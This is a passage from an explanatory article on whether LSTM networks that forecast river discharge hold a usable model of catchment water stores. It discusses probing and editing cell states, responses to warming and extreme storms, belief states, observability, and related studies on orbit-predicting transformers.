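Here $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The reading rises by $\delta\,\beta^\top\beta/\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = \delta$, and no smaller change to the cells would raise it as much. For example, if two cells have weights of 0.3 and 0.4, raising the reading by 0.5 means adding 0.6 to the first cell and 0.8 to the second.

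To run the test, researchers would save the cell state on one day, such as 1 March, and edit a copy of it. They would recalculate the hidden state from the edited cells, because the old hidden state would carry the unedited memory into the next day's gates. They would then run the model forward from both versions with the same weather. The difference between the two discharge series is the effect of the edit.

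Researchers would also need to know how much the discharge should rise after the edit. In the soil bucket described earlier, an extra 10 mm of water adds 1 mm to the discharge on the first day, 0.9 mm on the second and 0.81 mm on the third. In a real catchment, the effect should be larger if heavy rain follows while the soil is still wet, and fade as the soil drains and dries. A hydrological model that starts with wetter soil could supply the expected values, though it has errors of its own. If the discharge jumped for one day and then returned to normal, the edit would probably have disturbed the output without adding to any store.

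Finally, researchers would repeat the test with random changes of the same length. In a memory of 64 cells, a random change typically moves the probe's reading by about an eighth of $\delta$, because $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. If random changes affect the discharge as much as the edit does, the network is simply sensitive to disturbance. Random changes lower the discharge about as often as they raise it, so the comparison should use the size of each effect rather than the signed average.

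The probe published by Lees and colleagues would need refitting first, because its penalties shrink the weights. In the earlier single-cell example, a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.9 would mean adding 2.4 to the cell, rather than 1.1, to raise the reading by 1.

No published study seems to have edited the encoded store in a network that forecasts river discharge. Kratzert and colleagues tested what their snow cell resembles and which weather drives it, but not how it affects the predicted discharge.

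### Keeping the edited state realistic

An edit can produce a combination of cell values that no weather would. In the two-cell example, adding 10 to cell B alone makes the cells disagree, which never happens without an edit. The discharge stays the same because the probe read the copy of soil moisture that the forecast doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that the network ignores soil moisture. A large response can also be misleading if the edit pushes the gates to values they never reached in training.

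Using the covariance matrix of the cells, $\Sigma$, reduces this problem. The edit becomes

$$c'_t = c_t + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma\beta}{\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta}$$

The reading still rises by exactly $\delta$, but each cell now changes by as much as it typically differs when the reading is $\delta$ higher. In the example, the two cells always vary together, so an edit based on the probe for cell B adds 10 to both, and the discharge rises by the correct amount, 1 mm.

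However, this edit also changes whatever else in the memory usually accompanies wet soil. In a British catchment, wet soil is more common in winter, so the edit could also shift the memory towards its usual winter state. Calculating the covariances after subtracting each catchment's seasonal average would help. Cells that hold the last few days of rain would still change, and they could raise the predicted discharge by themselves. The response a week or two later would therefore be more informative than the response on the first day.

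Both edits also move the state in a straight line, while natural states may lie on a curve. In the pendulum network, the internal values form a ring whose radius corresponds to velocity. A straight line between two angles at the same velocity cuts across the ring, so the states along it correspond to other velocities. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits that follow the curve. For a river, a simple alternative would be to insert the network's cell state from the same catchment on the same calendar day of a wetter year, although that state would differ in more than soil moisture.

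The edited state should also change correctly afterwards. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test of this with a language model that tracks a state through a series of moves. The researchers change a hidden part of the state, leave the visible part alone, and check whether the model's next update follows the rules of the task. In hydrology, the equivalent is to check whether the water added by the edit drains at the right rate.

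### Edits in other physical models

Interventions have worked in several other networks, including the Othello network, whose predicted moves changed to fit an edited board. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, the researchers tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball in generated videos. They fitted a probe for the ball's direction and pushed the internal values towards "right" during the early, noisiest phase of generation. They used only random seeds that produced a ball rolling left without the edit, so they could attribute any rightward roll to the edit.

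Editing along the probe direction reversed the ball much more often than the control did in every model tested, and more often than the prompt did. This is good evidence that the encoded direction affects the video. But the ball can only roll left or right, whereas an edit to a river-forecasting network has to produce the right amount of water on the right days. The researchers also chose the ball's direction because it was the simplest target for which they found a usable edit, so a quantity that a probe can read may still be difficult to change.

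In *Physics Steering*, Fear (2025) edited Walrus, a large network trained to simulate physical systems. The method subtracts the network's internal values for one physical regime from those for a contrasting one, then adds the difference while the network runs. These edits could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down a simulation. Walrus is closer to a river model than a video generator is, but vorticity, like the pendulum's angle, is much easier to obtain from the input than soil moisture is. Success with Walrus is therefore only weak evidence that the same method would work on a river model.

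### A storm on one square

Researchers can also change the weather inputs instead of the cells and check whether the whole network responds as a catchment should. This test needs no probe and can reveal errors that correlation hides, but it doesn't show which cells are responsible for the response.

Li and colleagues did this with LandWM, their network for soil moisture in the US Southern Great Plains. They compared it with a version that replaces the water balance with an ordinary recurrent network. They added a storm of 20 to 50 mm to the rain data, either in the 9 km grid square around a sensor or in every square in the region. The table gives the median rise in soil moisture as a fraction of the soil's volume.

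| | Correlation with sensors | Storm on one square | Storm on the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| LandWM | 0.82 | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| Recurrent version | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Sensors after natural storms | – | 0.108 | 0.108 |

The two networks match the sensors almost equally well but respond very differently to rain. The recurrent version barely reacts to rain on a single square, although its satellite forecasts get much worse when the researchers remove all rain. LandWM reacts well to rain on a single square but far too weakly to regional rain, because it makes the share of rain that soaks in depend on rain in neighbouring squares.

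Natural storms usually cover many squares, so the many-square test, which the recurrent version passes, is more realistic than the single-square one. This error also can't occur in a river network that uses catchment averages, because it has no neighbouring squares. But the result shows that a correlation above 0.8 with measured soil moisture can occur alongside a response to rain that is wrong by a factor of three or more.

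### Warm days without rain

*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, published in *Water Resources Research*, reports a similar test for rivers. It covers 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicts discharge accurately. The researchers calculated impulse responses, which describe how a short, isolated change in precipitation, temperature or potential evapotranspiration affects the predicted discharge over the following days.

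In more than 70 percent of the rain-fed catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted discharge even without rain. It also made the catchment seem to respond faster. Warmer air dries the soil, so one would expect the opposite. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often treated potential evapotranspiration as a cause of snowmelt, although the actual cause is temperature.

Some of this could come from changing one input at a time. Temperature and potential evapotranspiration usually rise together, so a network could give one too positive an effect and the other too negative an effect, and still respond correctly when both change. This doesn't explain the positive responses to potential evapotranspiration that the study also reports in most rain-fed catchments.

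Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, suggest several causes, including seasonal patterns that link variables without one causing the other, training on very different catchments together, and missing inputs. For instance, if mild winter days tend to be wet, a network could learn to associate warmth with high flow. Its predictions would be accurate in an ordinary winter but wrong during a warm, dry spell.

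### Four degrees warmer

In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) mention the soil moisture match found by Lees and colleagues as a reason LSTMs might respond plausibly to a new climate. They tested whether LSTMs do so in 212 catchments around the Great Lakes by raising historical temperatures by 4 °C and leaving precipitation unchanged.

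Potential evapotranspiration was calculated in two ways. One method uses mainly temperature and is known to exaggerate the effect of warming. The other also accounts for the energy available from sunlight and gives a smaller increase in potential evapotranspiration. A model that has learned how evaporation works should therefore predict less water loss with the second method.

In three traditional models, average discharge fell by a median of 17 to 25 percent with the temperature method and 6 to 9 percent with the energy method. In the LSTM, it fell by 20 percent with the energy method, although the LSTM had predicted historical discharge much better than the traditional models. Wi and Steinschneider conclude that the LSTM had learned the historical correlation between temperature and water loss, and applied it where it no longer held.

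Neither conserving mass nor training on more catchments solved the problem. A mass-conserving LSTM's water loss hardly depended on the method used, although a version that also tied evaporation to potential evapotranspiration behaved much more like the traditional models. An LSTM trained on 531 US catchments lost 25 percent.

In an earlier experiment, Wi and Steinschneider found that an LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often predicted more annual discharge under warming, which they consider unrealistic. They also trained versions to predict a traditional model's evapotranspiration and soil moisture as well as discharge. These versions reproduced both quantities almost perfectly for historical weather, but predicted rising discharge under warming in more catchments. Accurate soil moisture inside a network, or even in its output, evidently doesn't guarantee that the discharge responds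 correctly.

These experiments depend on traditional models or on assumptions about what is plausible. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026, *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*) instead used observed warming. They trained models on data from 1960 to 1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps, then tested them on data from 2000 to 2023. In the table, the hybrid uses an LSTM to set the parameters of HBV, the traditional model, and the ranges cover different test set-ups.

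| | Median NSE | Change in NSE, cold to warm period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

Observed average discharge fell by 4.6 to 9.4 percent between the periods, but by 8.5 to 12.6 percent in the LSTM's simulations. The hybrid and HBV came close to the observed change. This supports the Great Lakes result with real measurements, although the LSTM's overestimate is much smaller here. The LSTM remained the most accurate model overall, so it may still be the best choice for predicting daily discharge in a slightly warmer climate.

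The direction of the error varies across studies, since the Californian LSTM lost too little water and the other two lost too much. Bohl and colleagues also cite work by Reichert and colleagues in which the sign of the response to a changed climate depended on the LSTM's settings and training data.

### Storms beyond the record

Extreme rain tests the memory more directly, because an LSTM has a fixed upper limit on discharge. The entries $h_k$ of its hidden state all lie between −1 and 1, so

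$$Q = b + \sum_k w_k h_k < b + \sum_k |w_k|$$

where the $w_k$ are the output weights and $b$ is the constant added to the weighted sum. No amount of rain can push the prediction past this limit.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated an average prediction limit of 73 mm per day for five LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. The training data included 66 days above that value, with a maximum of 183 mm, so the networks were trained on larger floods than they could predict. Because there were so few of these days, fitting them would have done little to reduce the training error.

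The researchers then chose 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rain with design storms, statistical estimates of rare rainfall that engineers use to plan dams and drains. The highest prediction was 60 mm per day, even when they supplied 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

For the three storms with the strongest response, the 300-year version had 39 percent more rain in a single day than the 50-year version. The LSTMs predicted a 6 percent higher peak discharge, while a hybrid model predicted a 51 percent higher one. Hydrologists expect discharge to rise at least in proportion to the rain in such a storm, because more and more of the catchment is already full.

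Part of the explanation is that some cells had reached the flat part of the tanh function. In one-day storms, at most about half to three-quarters of the cells had reached it, and heavier rain didn't increase the number. Baste and colleagues found that the input gate kept most of the extreme rain out of the cell state, or the forget gate discarded much of the earlier memory. A probe for soil moisture could therefore be accurate in ordinary weather but miss most of the water from an exceptional storm.

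Larger networks and more training data raised the LSTM's highest prediction. With 256 cells and training on Swiss and US catchments together, it reached 110 mm per day, still well below the Swiss record. The hybrid reached 144 mm. The experiment changed only precipitation, so temperature and sunshine may not have matched the storms, and it applied rainfall estimates for single weather stations to whole catchments. The upper limit follows from the output weights, so neither problem explains it.

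Other tests are more favourable to LSTMs. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether deep learning is unreliable for extreme floods by withholding the largest floods from training. According to Baste and colleagues, the LSTM beat one of two traditional models on the most extreme events in the US and was only slightly worse than the other. A later study with the same set-up found that a hybrid model did slightly better than the LSTM.

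These results are compatible with the Swiss ones. The US test compares the models' errors on floods that occurred, and a model can do better on that test while underestimating the largest floods. An upper limit also matters only when a flood comes close to it. For most rivers and most floods, an LSTM may be as good as the alternatives, but it would be risky to use one to design a dam for a 300-year storm.

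### An accurate store with the wrong rule

A network can fail in any of these ways and still represent soil moisture, because an encoded store can be accurate under familiar conditions even if the rule that updates it is wrong. For example, suppose the soil loses 3 mm of water on a typical 20 °C day, and the network has learned to remove 0.15 mm per degree. As long as warm days are also sunny days, its estimate of soil moisture will be about right. If the climate warms by 4 °C with the same sunshine, the network will remove 3.6 mm on a typical day. If the true loss is 3.2 mm, it will remove 40 mm too much over 100 such days.

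Similarly, PECAN's stores correlated with soil moisture even though it discarded much of the winter's snow. A probe fitted to historical data can't detect this kind of error, because the right and wrong rules give nearly the same values on that data.

In the state-space form, the error could lie in $f$, which updates the stores, or in $g$, which converts them into discharge. The network could also be relying on something other than the store that the probe reads. Running the probe during a warming experiment would help distinguish these cases. If the estimated soil moisture fell much further than a good hydrological model predicts, the error would probably lie in $f$, although the probe itself might be unreliable in weather it was not fitted to. If the estimate looked reasonable but the discharge did not, the error would more likely lie in $g$. Editing the cells tests $g$ separately, because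 it changes the store but not the weather.

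## When an encoded quantity amounts to a model of the world

An LSTM's memory can contain a good estimate of soil moisture even if the network's forecasts respond wrongly to a warmer climate. Whether such a network has a model of its catchment depends partly on the definition of "world model", which varies widely among researchers. *World Models* (2018) defines it as "a compressed spatial and temporal representation of the environment", which would cover almost any useful memory. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition and that the evidence on whether networks learn world models is mixed so far.

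Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three standards of increasing difficulty:

| Standard | What the network must do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Hold internal values from which a researcher can calculate the state | A probe that works on new data and does better than the same probe on an untrained network or on running sums of the inputs |
| Working state | Update the state correctly and base its predictions on it | Edits to the encoded state that change later predictions by the right amount, and correct responses to changed inputs |
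| Law | Apply the rule that governs the system to new tasks and conditions | Correct answers about related quantities after a few examples, or in conditions outside the training data |

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a definition close to the working-state standard. In its example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. The network uses a world model if its calculation passes through a simplified state, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, that is enough to determine the motor commands. The definition also excludes matches that follow trivially from the data or the task. A soil moisture estimate would presumably fail that condition if a running sum of rain could supply it equally well.

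### Why a good forecast needs hidden information

A network must keep some information about water stores to forecast river discharge well. Suppose a wet winter and a dry winter left the same values in an LSTM's memory on 1 March. If the weather after that date were the same, the network would predict the same April discharge in both years. The real river would carry more water after the wet winter, so at least one of the forecasts would be wrong.

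A forecaster usually can't know the hidden state exactly and has to work with probabilities. A belief state assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. For example, suppose the soil is either wet or dry and has a 90 percent chance of staying the same from one day to the next. The river is high on 80 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry days, and the forecaster sees only the river.

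| River so far | Chance of wet soil the next day | Chance of a high river the next day |
|---|---|---|
| No observations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| High, high | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| High, high, low | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The first high river raises the chance that the soil is wet from 0.5 to 0.8. Because the soil may change overnight, the chance for the next day is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The general rule is

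$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\eta$ is the row of probabilities before the observation $x$ and $\eta'$ is the row afterwards. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that state $i$ produces $x$ and then changes to state $j$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

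In this example, the chance of wet soil and the chance of a high river always rise and fall together, so a probe that seemed to find the belief about soil could be detecting only the forecast. Snow is a better test because, in a cold January, a catchment with 100 mm of snow and one with 400 mm may have the same forecast for the next day but very different forecasts for May.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks keep such distinctions. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by processes with three to five hidden states. Because they had designed the processes, they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence.

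For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs together form a fractal. A linear probe on 64 internal values reproduced this fractal. The match developed gradually during training. It held when the researchers fitted the probe to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs.

Another process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's encodings with the distances between the correct beliefs and found an $R^2$ of 0.95. The same comparison with next-symbol forecasts gave 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only later, as a network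 that forecasts river flow would have to do with January snow that melts in spring. No single layer contained all of these distinctions, and the probe recovered them only from all layers combined.

Shai and colleagues cite follow-up work by Keenan Pepper that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. They also cite a transformer Rick Goldstein built by hand that solves the three-bit process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so a linear probe is not guaranteed to work. These results meet the decoding standard with better controls than the river studies have, but they don't meet the working-state standard because Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks update their beliefs by the rule above.

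The argument needs some adjustment for rivers because a standard river network receives weather data but not the observed discharge, so it can't correct its estimate when the river is higher than expected. Training on squared error also rewards it only for predicting the average discharge for a given weather history.

The average amount of water in the soil isn't always enough to predict runoff. Suppose the soil can hold 100 mm of water and 15 mm of rain falls. If the soil is known to hold 90 mm already, 5 mm runs off. If it is equally likely to hold 80 or 100 mm, the average is still 90 mm, but the runoff is either 0 or 15 mm, with an average of 7.5 mm. An ideal memory would therefore need to store some information about uncertainty as well as the likely amount of water, and a probe for soil moisture would recover only part of its contents.

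### What discharge cannot reveal

Control engineers call a system observable if its inputs and outputs over time determine its hidden state. The fast and slow stores from the earlier example show how this works. The fast store, $F$, keeps half its water each day, the slow store, $S$, keeps 90 percent, and whatever leaves goes to the river. On two successive days without rain, the discharge is

$$Q_1 = 0.5F + 0.1S \qquad\qquad Q_2 = 0.25F + 0.09S$$

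If the river carries 6 mm and then 3.4 mm, the only solution is 10 mm in each store. But if both stores kept 90 percent of their water, the discharge would be $0.1(F+S)$ and then $0.09(F+S)$. A discharge record of any length would then determine only the sum of the two stores, not how the water was divided between them.

A river network estimates the stores from the weather, but it learns what to keep only from errors in its discharge predictions. Training therefore does not teach it to separate stores that affect discharge in the same way. In practice, observability is also a matter of degree, because errors in the records can hide a store that changes discharge only slightly. This may be one reason why the deepest soil layer had the lowest correlation in the British study.

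Accurate probes for four soil depths don't show that a network treats the layers as separate stores, because a probe can recover even an unobservable store, like the deep aquifer in the earlier example.

The theory guarantees only that a perfect forecaster keeps the information it needs to predict discharge. It could store this information in a form hydrologists would not choose, such as the total water that will reach the river within a month, whether from soil or groundwater. A retrained network could also encode the same information in different coordinates. An imperfect forecaster might merge more states, including those that differ only in their effects far in the future.

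### A test with new tasks

If networks can regroup states in this way, it is useful to know which grouping they rely on when they learn something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive-bias probe. The researchers generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state. They train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset, then compare the copies' answers on new inputs. Unlike a linear probe, the test does not look for the state in the network's internal values.

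When the number of states is finite, the probe gives two scores. The first measures whether a network respects the state, meaning that it gives the same answer for different inputs that lead to the same state. For a river, one large storm and three weeks of drizzle might leave the same amount of water in the soil, and a network that generalises from soil moisture should then treat them alike. The second measures whether the network distinguishes states, meaning that it tends to give different answers for inputs that lead to different states. Both scores are necessary because a network that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score on the first.

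Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to networks that predict moves either in Othello or along a line of five positions. The line resembles a small water store, since each move raises or lowers the position by one or leaves it unchanged, and the position has a limit at either end. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| | Respects the state | Distinguishes states |
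|---|---|---|
| LSTM on the line, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM on the line, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| LSTM on Othello, untrained | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM on Othello, trained | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer on Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer on Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Of the five network designs tested, the LSTM scored highest on the line task, which is mildly encouraging for hydrologists. On Othello, training made the LSTM better at treating inputs with the same state alike, but worse at distinguishing inputs with different states. Even so, 99.6 percent of the trained LSTM's top moves were legal. A network can therefore be almost perfect at its original task without generalising from the true state.

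The networks seem to generalise partly from a coarser state that groups boards with the same legal moves. In every design, their answers were more alike for two different boards with the same legal moves than for two boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of moves.

The theory permits this kind of regrouping for the next move but not for the whole game, because two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different ones later. The networks may have failed to keep the distinction between such boards, or they may have kept it without using it to generalise.

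The original training still raised the LSTM's accuracy in judging which player had more discs from 79 to 90 percent. It also greatly improved transformers' accuracy on this task, although it lowered their score for distinguishing boards. A network with a low score on the inductive-bias probe may therefore still have learned something useful for other tasks.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For their best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets and their stars in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers simulated every orbit with Newton's laws, so they knew both the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and the true law.

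They then ran the inductive-bias probe with 100 small datasets whose answers were linear functions of this state. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar states.

They also trained the network further to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

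$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. Three of the formulas did not contain the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers in all five samples.

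Unobservable mass could explain some of this failure, but not all of it. A light planet's path depends on its star's mass and hardly at all on its own, so positions contain almost no information about $m_1$. But Vafa and colleagues gave the network two labelled points from each test orbit, which should be enough to work out the missing factor. In a separate test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses altogether, and the predicted forces were still poor.

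The result is strong evidence that a network can predict accurately without meeting the law standard. It doesn't show that the network lacks information about force, because further training changes the network. Studies published in 2026 have questioned both the original training and how the test measures what a network has learned.

### Does the training or the test explain the failure?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the training set-up made Newton's law hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other pair, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of the bins with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86.

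Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, then fitted linear probes for force and for the shape of the orbit:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
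|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given two past positions encodes the force, as in Newton's account of orbits, while one given 100 encodes an ellipse, as in Kepler's geometric account. The networks given more past positions made more accurate forecasts, so choosing a network by its accuracy would have favoured one that encodes force less precisely.

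Liu and colleagues also set an easier problem. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, but working out an unknown mass also requires the planet's acceleration, which takes a third position to measure. A network limited to two positions would therefore probably have failed on Vafa and colleagues' data. The evidence also comes from linear probes, so it meets the decoding standard but doesn't show that the networks would apply Newton's law to a new task.

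River LSTMs resemble the short-context networks in that they update their memory from only the previous day's memory and the current day's weather. But that memory can summarize the whole year, so the design does not force an LSTM to learn local physical rules.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the problem lies in the test. They repeated the orbital experiment and used 50 sets of orbits from outside the training conditions to compare a linear probe on the frozen network with several alternatives.

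| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Further training of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The frozen network evidently contained much more accessible information about force than its inputs did. Further training weakened the encoding of speed and distance but left the encoding of mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute the weakening partly to the data used for this training, in which every star had the same mass. More varied data may therefore weaken these encodings less.

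Further training can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulated supernova, the original network predicted poorly and the frozen probe had an average error of 140 percent. Further training of the whole network reduced the error to 18 percent, but only because the network learned the new task from its labels.

However, this doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues, whose test addresses whether a network uses information about force when it learns a related task. A network may contain that information and still fail to use it. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the frozen network is also only approximate. It includes a $1/r^2$ term but adds a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass, while Newton's law multiplies the masses by $1/r^2$.

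A network that does better after further training would be a more direct reply. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict changes in a planet's position relative to its star, with an added objective that rewarded it for predicting how its own encoding of the planet would change from one moment to the next. They then trained it further with only 25 labelled forces per orbit.

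The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces is 1 when the predicted direction is perfect. Averaged over 16 cases, it rose from 0.337 for an ordinary network to 0.544. With the star's mass doubled and no retraining, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413. The improvement is real but modest, because a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. The force always points from the planet to the star, so the input positions are enough to determine its direction. The force results come from a single pretraining run.

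The replies make it less likely that transformers are unable to represent Newtonian forces, but none shows an ordinary orbit predictor recovering Newton's law and applying it reliably to a new task.

### Soil moisture by each standard

On a generous reading, a network that forecasts river flow has a partial model of its catchment. It turns months of weather into an estimate that tracks soil moisture in hundreds of places, and in theory a good forecaster must keep this kind of information. Hydrologists also fit the soil stores in their own models to discharge, so it would be unfair not to call an LSTM's estimate "soil moisture" only because it is spread over many cells.

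This reading needs the decoding standard, which the river studies meet only in part because they lack a comparison with an untrained network.

On the strict reading, a network must meet at least the working-state standard to be called a "world model". No published river study seems to have made the edits that this standard requires, and the warming experiments are evidence that several LSTMs don't meet the law standard.

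Requiring a network to have learned a law is harder to justify for river forecasting than for predicting orbits. Newton's law is short, exact and the same for every planet, but hydrologists have no equally simple equation for how a whole catchment releases its water. The water balance is exact if you count every inflow and outflow, but the rules for drainage and evaporation are approximations that vary between models. A fair version of the standard would therefore require the network to behave correctly in new conditions, for example to predict the correct water loss in a warmer climate, but not to use any particular formula.

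The inductive-bias probe could make the comparison more precise. Researchers could train an LSTM on discharge from a simulated catchment with known stores, then train copies of it on small datasets whose answers depend only on those stores. If the copies gave similar predictions for different weather histories that led to the same stored water, and did so more consistently than copies of an untrained LSTM, this would be good evidence that the network generalises from stored water. Researchers would also need to probe the frozen network, because further training can add or erase information.

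The requirements depend on the use. Someone using a river-forecasting network to estimate soil moisture in catchments without sensors needs a probe that works in new catchments, but doesn't need to know how the network uses the information. A water manager planning reservoirs for a warmer climate needs the network to respond correctly to warming.
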